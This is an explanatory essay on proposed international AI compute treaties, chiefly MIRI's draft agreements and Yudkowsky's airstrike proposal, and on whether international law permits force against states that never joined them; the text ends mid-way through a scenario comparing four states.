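# Enforcing an international AI compute treaty by force against states that never joined

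## What is a compute treaty, and which states could stay outside it?

A compute treaty is an agreement between states that caps or supervises the training of artificial intelligence (AI) above a stated amount of computation. "Compute" means the processing power used to train or run an AI system. No such treaty exists, but researchers and campaign groups have published several proposals since 2023, many of them out of concern about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Some proposals would also allow members, as a last resort, to attack AI facilities in states that never joined. But a treaty ordinarily binds only the states that agreed to it, and international law forbids most uses of force between states.

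### Why the proposals limit compute

A finished AI model is a set of files, and anyone who holds the files can copy them easily. But training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which few firms can supply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, says in its *Summary* of a 2025 draft treaty that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates them on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Compute is therefore "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable," according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), who repeat the phrase from earlier research in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals. Governments can find large clusters of chips, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and inspectors can count them.

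Compute is also a rough proxy for danger, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. A treaty would ideally limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so the proposals limit training compute instead. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run is the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the length of the run in seconds.

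*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), contains the most detailed treaty text. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must report it to the treaty's technical body, give access to all the training code and data, and get written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Some existing models already exceed these limits. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

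A second rule requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which are NVIDIA data-center chips, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares the cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. The rule is meant to make a forbidden run on unmonitored chips impossibly slow. One H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second, so sixteen at full speed need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, but only about ten weeks to reach the post-training ceiling of 10^23 and about a week to reach 10^22. The rule is therefore much more effective at preventing violations of the top limit than of the lower ones, for which the draft has to rely more on intelligence services, inspections and whistleblowers.

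Compute thresholds do not track danger closely. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, though some trigger supervision and others a ban. They also report the criticism that scaling laws are patterns in past data, which may not hold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. They therefore want to restrict research on better training methods as well, and they describe their own thresholds as guesses, deliberately set low. A developer who crosses 10^24 FLOP has not necessarily built anything dangerous, but Article II of the draft requires members to assume that unauthorized development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence.

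### Why a single holdout matters

Supporters of a treaty argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape human control, and that the result would be equally bad for people everywhere. If they are right, a limit that covers only willing states does little more than delay the danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think that if the United States and China both halted, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up with today's leaders in a couple of years.

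Scher and colleagues contrast a compute treaty with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, and it survived even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built bombs outside it. They believe that a compute treaty could not survive a single failure of this kind.

A holdout could also undo the treaty without building anything dangerous. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that China and the NATO countries have joined while some less capable states remain outside. One of these states acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center. Members might then want to leave to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a leading data center so far took about four months, so Finke proposes letting members leave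 on four months' notice, which would protect them against an outsider that catches up. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, which would protect everyone against a member that quits in order to race.

Such a holdout might not appear. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every state. States that joined would be rewarded with access to AI infrastructure, while those that refused would face sanctions and lose legal access to AI chips. Still, a government might have decent reasons to refuse. Under the draft, the United States and China would at first be the only states on the governing council, and their inspectors could veto any other member's medium-sized training run. A state that saw AI mainly as a route to growth would be giving up a lot because of other people's assessment of the risk.

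That assessment is contested. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree on how likely a loss of control is and how soon it might happen. The figures Scher and colleagues offer are opinions, such as those from a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything. Others accept that the danger is real but think it is manageable. They argue that societies can build defences as they have against other technologies, developers can use AI to help make AI safe, and governments can wait for warning signs before imposing a pause.

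Scher and colleagues answer that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, favor the attacker however good the defence, that early systems may be too unreliable to trust with safety research, and that no one knows how to recognize the last safe moment to stop. These are good reasons to doubt that defence and delay would be enough, but they don't show that defence and delay would fail, and the case for overriding a holdout seems to need something closer to that. Members accepted the risk assessment when they joined, but a holdout may have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

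### Four positions a state can be in

A party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty in force. States usually consent by ratifying the treaty, a formal act that often follows a vote in parliament, or by acceding to it, which is how a state joins a treaty it did not sign at the start. Only parties owe the treaty's full duties.

Signing a treaty often does not bind a state to its terms until the state also ratifies it. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but has never ratified it, so the convention does not require it to make declarations or accept inspections. Until a signatory makes clear that it will not join, however, it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A country that signed a compute treaty and then rushed through an enormous training run before ratifying would arguably breach that duty.

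A state that never joined owes nothing under the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel stand in that position toward the NPT.

North Korea was a party to the NPT and announced its withdrawal in 2003. A state that withdraws under a treaty's own terms is free of its duties from then on, but other states may dispute whether it followed those terms. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's exit as legitimate. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, allows a state to leave as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the other parties. If a treaty has no exit clause, there is generally no right to leave unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies one. MIRI's draft allows a state to withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that period, the coalition may act to ensure that the departing state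 keeps no capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the state must cooperate. A withdrawing state would have agreed to this beforehand, unlike a state that never joined.

The last three are all non-parties, though they differ in what they once promised. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. It is not a party to the NPT, but it treats itself as bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

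### Law, force and legitimacy

Treaties are only one source of international law. Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law, even if no treaty contains them. A few rules, called peremptory norms (*jus cogens*), rank higher, and the international community of states as a whole accepts that they allow no exception. The bans on genocide and slavery are standard examples. Some duties are also owed to all (*erga omnes*), which means that every state has a legal interest in their observance, even if a breach does not harm it directly.

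Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars states from threatening or using force against each other, a rule called the prohibition of force. The Charter has two exceptions. A state may defend itself, or help another defend itself, if an armed attack occurs, and the UN Security Council may authorize force to maintain or restore international peace and security. Bombing a data center in another country without its consent is a use of force on any ordinary reading, so treaty members would need to justify it under one of these exceptions.

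A strike on a holdout, meaning a state that never joined the treaty, is legal if it conforms with existing law. Legitimacy is the moral right to rule or coerce, and an action can be legitimate without being legal. An independent commission on the Kosovo war concluded in 2000 that NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, which the Security Council had not authorized, was illegal but legitimate. The Council could also lawfully authorize an unjust strike. An argument that striking a holdout would save lives bears on the strike's legitimacy but does not by itself make it lawful.

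### Where international agreement stands

As of late November 2026, governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of accidents, but not to limit training. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to open an intergovernmental dialogue. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a first session took place before the two presidents met again in Washington in September. In parallel announcements from that summit, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026), both governments promised a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American text calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration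 uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't imply that the two governments share a view about machines that outthink humans.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes his speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Rivalry over hardware continued, and three days before the meeting Washington again tightened China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent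 says*.

An early step on MIRI's suggested path to a treaty is to set up secure channels between American and Chinese officials, so the incident channel could count as a start. The next steps are advance notice of major training runs, joint tests of verification, and then negotiated limits. Nothing in the published announcements goes that far, and the experts VOA interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance. Trump has since said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

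China says it wants the United Nations at the center of AI governance, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported after the September summit. The UN's own efforts are at an early stage. At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, which closed on November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to "begin discussions" on a shared framework for managing AI risk. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed a separate Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

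## What force do the published proposals allow against states outside the treaty?

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 TIME article by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He proposed that governments shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which developers train most AI models, and track every GPU sold, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, members should fear a war less than a breach of the halt, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

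Yudkowsky also wanted nuclear-armed allies to declare that they would run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Vice reported this under the starker headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, and some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He rejected that reading in Twitter posts, which a forum user collected in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*. He meant that members should destroy the data center with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened to use nuclear weapons. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. The forum user thought the misreading was easier to make than Yudkowsky acknowledged, since some people seemed to have reached it on their own.

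Yudkowsky argued that governments should announce any intention to use force well in advance, because wars can start when one side misjudges what the other will fight over. For example, Britain, the United States and China might believe that a large training run could kill everyone, while Russia starts building a data center for one. If Russia expects a nuclear threat to make the others back down, but they think they must strike anyway, this could lead to a nuclear war that clearer warnings might have prevented. He added that the allies should be explicit even if they were wrong about the danger. This is a good argument for announcing a policy of striking, but it doesn't support the policy itself.

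In the same posts, Yudkowsky conceded to his critics that most international agreements bind only their signatories. He called an alliance's declared intent to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary", though he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He thought a plan that needed every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible, which left the extraordinary option, but he did not expect governments to take it.

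Yudkowsky answered the charge that he was calling for violence by saying that all law ultimately rests on force, but that lawful force differs from unlawful force. Someone who shoots a city councilor over a zoning rule cannot excuse it by calling the rule violent. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a later essay defending a draft AI treaty, ties the difference to predictability, because people can foresee lawful force and avoid it. But the same is true of the force threatened in any ultimatum. If an alliance announced that it would bomb a holdout's data center, the holdout could foresee the airstrike and avoid it by not building. The councilor has authority over the city's residents because they live under its government, and a state outside a treaty has no such relation to the treaty's members. Whether a strike on that state counts as lawful force depends on whether any law gives the members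 that power.

### What the 2025 draft treaty denies to outsiders

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turns the idea of the airstrike into legal clauses. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and write that they are "not well-versed in international law." Scher and colleagues reused much of the text in their November 2025 agreement and kept the article on force almost word for word. They put a different body in charge and left out the disclaimer, though they too want experts to review the text.

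Article I forbids parties to develop superintelligence or to let anyone in their territory do so. It also allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and it requires each party to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent such development in non-party states. This duty is stronger than the one in Article I of the NPT, which commits nuclear-armed members not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others make them. The drafters defend the stronger duty in a footnote that compares a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

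Much of the pressure on outsiders would come through trade. Article VI sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-parties. Members would also need the treaty body's permission to sell outsiders other advanced chips, defined as those made on a 28-nanometer process or better. That includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Refusing to sell is not a use of force, and a state can generally decline to export its own goods unless it has promised otherwise in a trade agreement. These export limits are therefore on much safer legal ground than the airstrikes, though they might hurt a holdout's economy much more than losing one data center would.

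Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members could hardly prove from outside that a half-trained system would meet that definition, but the same article doesn't require them to. They must presume that a training run aims at superintelligence if it exceeds the limit in Article IV and the treaty's technical body has not authorized it. This applies even if a non-party is training a large model to translate between its national languages. Article II provides no way to rebut the presumption.

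The limits can also change quickly. The head of the technical body may immediately alter the training limit, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if delay would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the treaty's executive council approves it for longer. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, each party has a vote in the conference that elects most of the council. A non-party has no vote. Its data center could be within the limits one month and over them the next, and Article III does not require anyone to warn that state.

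### When a single member may strike

Article XII of the draft authorizes "protective actions", meaning sabotage, seizure or military attack to stop prohibited AI development. It bases them on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, although a state that builds a data center has not attacked anyone in the ordinary sense.

Each party to the treaty may take protective action on its own if there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting, or imminently intends to conduct, activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits. The action must be necessary and proportionate. The executive council can recommend such action, but a party does not have to wait for a recommendation, a vote or an inspection.

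The draft doesn't define credible evidence. A party's own intelligence service could collect it, assess it and keep it secret. The party must publish a statement when it acts, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the purpose, identify the targets, set the conditions for stopping and promise to stop when they are met, but it doesn't have to include the evidence. For a large training run, the party needs to show only that the run exceeds the limit without authorization, because Article II presumes that such a run is aimed at superintelligence. The presumption doesn't extend to the rules on chip clusters or restricted research, so in those cases a party would need some further sign that the activity had that aim.

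Protective actions are supposed to be a last resort. Members should first try measures such as economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations." That exception could cover most of the cases the drafters worry about. They justify pre-emptive action by the scale and speed of the threat, and a state that already had enough chips might finish a forbidden training run before sanctions did much harm.

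Scher and colleagues discuss a related weakness in their own agreement. It lets existing AI chips keep running under supervision so that people can keep using present AI services, but a state that decided to defy the agreement could then move quickly. If members scrapped the chips and chip factories instead, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far more time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version and rely on strong verification to compensate. They don't spell out that this choice would also leave less time for diplomacy before a member used its air force.

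Article XII lists cyber sabotage, interdiction or seizure of chip clusters, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and physical disablement of specific facilities or assets. Article II defines AI hardware to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment, so the targets extend beyond the chips. The list does not mention attacks on researchers, but it does not rule them out, because it only describes what protective actions "may include". Attackers must minimize harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

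Other limits are firmer. The attacker may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory, extracting resources, changing the regime or pursuing wider military aims, and it may not occupy territory permanently. It must stop when the treaty body certifies that the activity has ceased, when the target's surrender or destruction of its chip clusters or related assets has been verified, or when the attacker itself decides that the threat has abated. The second condition can include safeguards against restricted research, so a non-party might have to accept something like the treaty's inspections to end the attack, without getting a member's vote or access to chips.

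Article XII is also meant to keep other states out of the conflict. Parties agree not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation or an act of aggression, and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. A party that has a defence pact with the target therefore seems to have promised to stand aside. The target itself has made no such promise, so the treaty's safeguards against escalation do not bind the government with the strongest reason to retaliate.

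The commentary in both drafts cites as precedents the UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Iran and Iraq were both parties to the NPT, so they are awkward precedents for acting against a state that never joined the treaty. Scher and colleagues say precedents show that a measure is feasible, not that it will work. Precedents also do not show by themselves that the measure was lawful.

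### A charge the non-party cannot answer

A protective action requires conduct "in violation of" Article I or one of Articles IV to VIII, whether or not the target is a party. But these articles mainly set out what parties promise to do. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, for instance, Article IV begins "Each Party agrees to ban and prohibit AI training" above the thresholds. A state that never joined has not made this promise, so it cannot break it by training above the thresholds.

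The drafters may have meant only that the non-party is doing the sort of thing these articles forbid. If so, they could refer instead to activities that *would* violate the treaty if the state were a party, though this would make a gap in the argument easier to see. The word "violation" helps to explain why others may act against a member, because members agreed to the limits and to the consequences of crossing them, but a non-party agreed to neither. Without that word, Article XII has to rest entirely on self-defence, and the number of FLOP in a training run matters only as evidence of a threat.

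A non-party would also have trouble contesting the facts. Under Article XI, only a party may raise a concern about another party's conduct, including misuse of protective actions. The other party must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain its conduct within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complainant can take it to the council or request an inspection. Article X allows the council to ask a non-party for information, which gives that state a chance to reply, but neither article gives it a right to see the evidence or be heard before a strike.

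Another party could complain on the non-party's behalf, and the council must review every protective action even if nobody complains. If the council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can increase monitoring of the attacker, require it to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions. These penalties could deter a reckless member, but they come after the attack. They don't include compensation for the state whose data center was destroyed, even if the evidence turns out to be false.

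The drafters give a reasonable defence of putting the threat of force in writing. They think governments that understood the danger would be willing to use limited force anyway, and they note that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. Stating the threat openly should strengthen deterrence, and it allows the treaty to set conditions against misuse. Article XII is probably better than a treaty that doesn't mention force but whose members are planning airstrikes anyway. However, members owe all of these duties to one another, and a non-party has no means under the treaty to enforce them.

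### States that withdraw

Article XV allows a party to withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same formula but requires only 90 days. Before leaving the AI treaty, a state must either transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, into the treaty body's control, or permanently disable them. As a non-party, it remains subject to protective actions if there is credible evidence that it is working on superintelligence.

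The drafters admit that these disarmament duties go further than the withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties. They hope the duties will make an attack on a departing state less likely, but a government determined to race could ignore them. They also concede in the commentary that sanctions failed to stop North Korea after it left the NPT.

The commentary also mentions stronger barriers that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install killswitches in each other's data centers. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving them. Members could also place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. A state would accept these arrangements while it was a member, so they raise fewer problems of consent than bombing does. They would do little about a state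 that had never joined and already had its own chips.

### Who judges the strike

The two drafts differ most in who would review a strike. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, a fifteen-member executive council would review it. The council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others that the parties elect by region. Each member has one vote, most decisions need a majority, and no member has a veto. With all members present, eight votes could condemn an American or a Chinese strike. The council would have to report its review to a conference of all the parties.

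In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the council at first consists of the United States and China, with no conference above it. All "proactive" council decisions require consensus. If a finding of misuse counts as one, either country could block a finding against its own strike, and any other member that struck a non-party could avoid a finding with the support of just one of them. Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that it can act quickly and that no agreement would work without these two countries. Those are good reasons to give both countries a large role in setting the rules, but weaker reasons to let each block a judgment on its own use of force.

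| | *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Intelligence that an outsider is building a GPU cluster | "Credible evidence" of work aimed at superintelligence in violation of the treaty | Same |
| Who may strike | Allied countries | Any single party | Any single party |
| Earlier steps | None stated | Sanctions and other pressure, except in emergencies | Same |
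| Review afterwards | None stated | Fifteen-member council, by majority | United States and China, by consensus |
| Hearing for a non-party | None stated | No right to one | No right to one |

### How much would depend on force?

In a companion post about non-parties, the MIRI Technical Governance Team presents force as the last in a long series of measures. Members would share access to AI infrastructure with states that join, give poorer countries technical help and pay part of their monitoring costs. They would deny chips to states that refuse to join and ban imports of AI services from non-parties. They would also forbid their own citizens and companies to fund, teach or equip banned research abroad. Researchers who moved to a non-party to continue such work would risk arrest.

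If a state still made credible progress toward superintelligence, the post describes an escalation from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware, with destruction in extreme cases. But an earlier passage on discouraging states from staying outside the agreement lists "disruption or sabotage" of prohibited research alongside trade restrictions. This is hard to reconcile with Article XII, which counts sabotage as a protective action and therefore a last resort. If the earlier passage allows sabotage before that point, a non-party could suffer cyberattacks over research that its own laws permit, long before anyone thought a superintelligence was close.

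The team has good reason to expect that chip controls would restrain most outside states without force. If the United States, China and their close allies belonged to the coalition, an outsider would find it almost impossible to make leading AI chips, and its existing stock would wear out or become obsolete. The post therefore calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. Force would matter mainly if one of those countries refused or withdrew, or if another country acquired a large stock before the controls took hold. Such a country would probably be rich and technically advanced, and it might have nuclear weapons or an ally that does. Weak states are therefore the least likely to require airstrikes, while striking the few states that could defy the treaty would carry the most danger, which is why Yudkowsky had to discuss nuclear retaliation.

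Under Finke's proposal, members could respond to the same danger without attacking anyone, by leaving the treaty on four months' notice and resuming their own training. MIRI would see this as a failure, because it restarts the race the treaty was meant to stop, and MIRI believes that anyone who wins that race kills everyone. A government that put the risk from a single large training run at a few percent, or thought it could wait for clearer warning signs, might well prefer leaving the treaty to bombing a nuclear power.

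## What can a treaty do to a state that never joined it?

A treaty does not create duties or rights for a state that is not a party to it unless that state consents. Lawyers call this the third-party rule, or *pacta tertiis*. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the rule, and Articles 35 to 37 explain how a non-party, which the Convention calls a "third state", can consent.

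A treaty creates a duty for a state that never joined it only if the parties meant it to and the state expressly accepts the duty in writing. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the convention, had proposed requiring express acceptance without mentioning writing, so the final text is stricter. Rights arise more easily, because a state that the parties meant to give a right is presumed to agree until it indicates otherwise. The Commission reasoned that nobody can really impose a right on a state, since the state can always decline to use it.

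Under Article 37, the parties can change or cancel a duty that a third state has accepted only if that state consents, unless they and that state had agreed otherwise. They can revoke a right they gave it unless they meant the right to be irrevocable.

Suppose a compute treaty offered AI services to any state that trained no model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A state that never joined could use the services, but Article 36 would require it to meet that condition while it did. It could also give up the services and start a large training run the next day without breaking a promise.

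### Why consent matters

Roman law had a similar rule for private contracts. The French jurist Georges Scelle objected in 1934 that treaties are too unlike contracts for international law to borrow the rule, but few followed him. The Commission thought the rule rested partly on contract law and partly on the sovereignty and independence of states. It called the ban on imposing duties on states outside a treaty "one of the bulwarks of the independence and equality of States."

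States are equal in law, whatever their power, so none of them can legislate for another. If the United States and China could bind Brazil by signing a treaty, Brazil would be their subject rather than their equal. A hundred states have no more authority over Brazil than two, unless Brazil has accepted an institution through which they can exercise it. Treaties bind states because they agreed to them, so a treaty does not bind a state that has not agreed. *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, a chapter in a scholarly commentary, calls this rule the negative side of the principle that states must keep their agreements.

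The same chapter notes that the rule is not absolute. A treaty's rules can come to bind outsiders as customary law, and UN members have agreed to carry out binding decisions of the Security Council. The convention also allows for terms that states impose on an aggressor in conformity with the UN Charter. The Commission's members disagreed about whether a treaty could give an outsider a right before the outsider accepted it, but all agreed that a treaty by itself creates no duties for non-parties.

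The third-party rule applies even to states that are not parties to the Vienna Convention, such as the United States, which signed it without ratifying it, and France, which never joined. The rule is much older than the convention, and courts apply it as customary law.

### Three refusals

In 1923 Finland accused Soviet Russia of breaking promises of autonomy for Eastern Carelia, a Russian province on the Finnish border. Russia had made the promises in a 1920 peace treaty and an attached declaration. Finland belonged to the League of Nations, the predecessor of the UN, but Russia did not. Burton (2019) recounts in *Searching for the Eastern Carelia Principle* that the League's Council could not start its dispute procedure without Russian consent, so Finland suggested that the Council ask the Permanent Court of International Justice for an advisory opinion instead. Foreign minister Georgy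 Chicherin replied by telegram that Russia would take no part. He recalled that his government had already said it would treat any attempt to apply the League's rules for non-members to Russia as a hostile act.

The Permanent Court declined to answer. It held that a state outside the League did not have to submit to the League's methods of settling disputes unless it consented, and Russia had not consented. Lawyers soon questioned the opinion's weight as a precedent, and Burton argues that today's International Court of Justice should have discretion to advise on a dispute even if one side objects. That discretion would let the Court give advice, but it would not make a state answerable to the institutions of a treaty it never joined.

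MIRI's draft treaty requires "the nation in which the site is present" to open a suspected AI site within 24 hours of a call for inspection. Other parts of the same clause suggest that it was meant for parties to the treaty. Even if it was also meant for outsiders, it would not bind them, just as the League's procedure did not bind Russia. An outside government that refused an inspection would look suspicious, perhaps with good reason, but it would not be breaching the treaty.

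Switzerland's case was harder because it had conditionally accepted an article of the treaty. Parts of France near Geneva had been free of French customs duties since the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Article 435 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, to which Switzerland was not a party, declared these arrangements out of date. Switzerland told France in a note that it could "acquiesce" in the article only on certain conditions, and that it did not accept the end of the free zones. France later argued before the Permanent Court that Article 435 had abolished the zones. As the International Law Commission explains, the Court held that the article bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it in that note. In its final judgment of 1932, the Court ordered France to pull back its customs line.

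A non-party can accept one part of a treaty and refuse the rest. For example, a country with a large chip industry might agree in writing to report chip exports but reject the cap on training. Members could hold it to the reporting, but they could not treat its cooperation as acceptance of the cap.

Germany had gone further towards joining a treaty than Switzerland had. It had signed the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf, which contained a method for dividing the seabed between neighbours, but had never ratified the convention. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), Denmark and the Netherlands, which were both parties, argued before the International Court of Justice that Germany had accepted the method through its conduct and public statements. The Court disagreed. It held that when a treaty provides a formal way to accept it, judges should not lightly presume that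 a state which hasn't used that way has accepted the treaty by another. Only very definite and consistent conduct could support such a finding. The Court also rejected the argument that the method had become customary international law.

A government that signed a compute treaty, praised it and kept its own training runs small for several years would still not be bound by the cap. It may have kept its runs small because it had few chips.

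### A duty to stop and a permission to attack

Defenders of strikes on outsiders can easily confuse two claims: that the treaty obliges an outsider not to train above the limit, and that it permits members to attack an outsider that does. Article 35 rules out the first claim, since the outsider has accepted no such obligation. The second looks easier to defend because it seems to concern only the members, who have all agreed.

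Every state has a right not to be attacked, under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and customary law. A treaty that permits its members to bomb a non-party would take away part of that non-party's right. The International Law Commission notes that tribunals have firmly held that a treaty does not change a non-party's rights or create duties for it without its consent.

In the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928, the United States and the Netherlands both claimed a small island. Spain had ceded the Philippines to the United States by treaty in 1898, and the island lay inside the boundaries in that treaty. The Netherlands had taken no part in the treaty. The arbitrator, Max Huber, wrote that a treaty "cannot be interpreted as disposing of the rights of independent third Powers," and awarded the island to the Netherlands. By the same reasoning, the members of a compute treaty can hardly use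 it to remove a non-member's legal protection from airstrikes.

Even if the treaty's limit did bind a state that never joined, members would need a separate legal basis for striking it. A party that trains above the limit breaches a duty, but other parties may not bomb it for that reason alone. They can suspend the treaty or take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps in response to a wrong, but countermeasures may not include force. Conversely, a state under armed attack may defend itself even if the attacker never joined an arms control treaty.

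Members can waive their own complaints. The parties to MIRI's draft, for example, promise not to treat each other's measured strikes as aggression, but that promise binds only them. A non-party whose data center was destroyed can still call the strike aggression, demand compensation and ask the Security Council for help. It can also defend itself if the strike was an unlawful armed attack, and other non-parties may take its side.

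A party to the compute treaty that has a defence pact with the target might still owe the target help. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, the pact governs relations between the two allies, because it is the only one of the two treaties both have joined. If the pact covers the attack, the party must break its promise to either its ally or the coalition. The compute treaty cannot release it from the pact without the ally's consent.

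If the draft's article on force did authorize attacks that the Charter forbids, the whole treaty might be void, including its rules on training runs and chips. Lawyers generally count the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, and Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it. Article 44 does not let them remove the offending clause and keep the rest. A court would probably avoid this result by reading the article as allowing only what self-defence already allows, which would give members no new right to use force. The draft's appeal to Article 51 of the Charter supports that reading.

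Under Article 36, an outsider could invoke the draft's limits on force, such as the ban on annexing territory, if the parties meant to give it that right. But in the Swiss case, the Permanent Court warned that judges should not lightly presume such an intention. The draft reserves its complaints procedure for parties, which suggests that its drafters did not intend to give outsiders such a right. A compute treaty could instead give any state accused of dangerous training a right to be heard, much as the UN Charter lets non-members bring disputes to the Security Council.

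### Four states start the same training run

Suppose four states each start a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is twice the limit in MIRI's draft treaty and about half the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. One state is a party to the treaty, one has signed but not ratified it, one never joined, and one has withdrawn. MIRI's draft has no clause on signature or ratification, so suppose too that the negotiators added a clause requiring ratification, as is usual in arms control.

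Under the draft, a party whose run breaches the treaty must halt it and report it, and the treaty body can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware. Under the Vienna Convention, the other parties can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty with the offender if the breach is serious enough. Any one of them may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, which is plausible for a treaty meant to stop a race.

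The signatory owes only the interim duty under Article 18 not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It is doubtful that this run would breach that duty. A common test is whether the act would make later compliance impossible or pointless, and training a model smaller than some that already exist would hardly do that. The other states could not rely on the draft's presumption that any run over the limit aims at superintelligence, because that presumption is a treaty term the signatory has not yet accepted.

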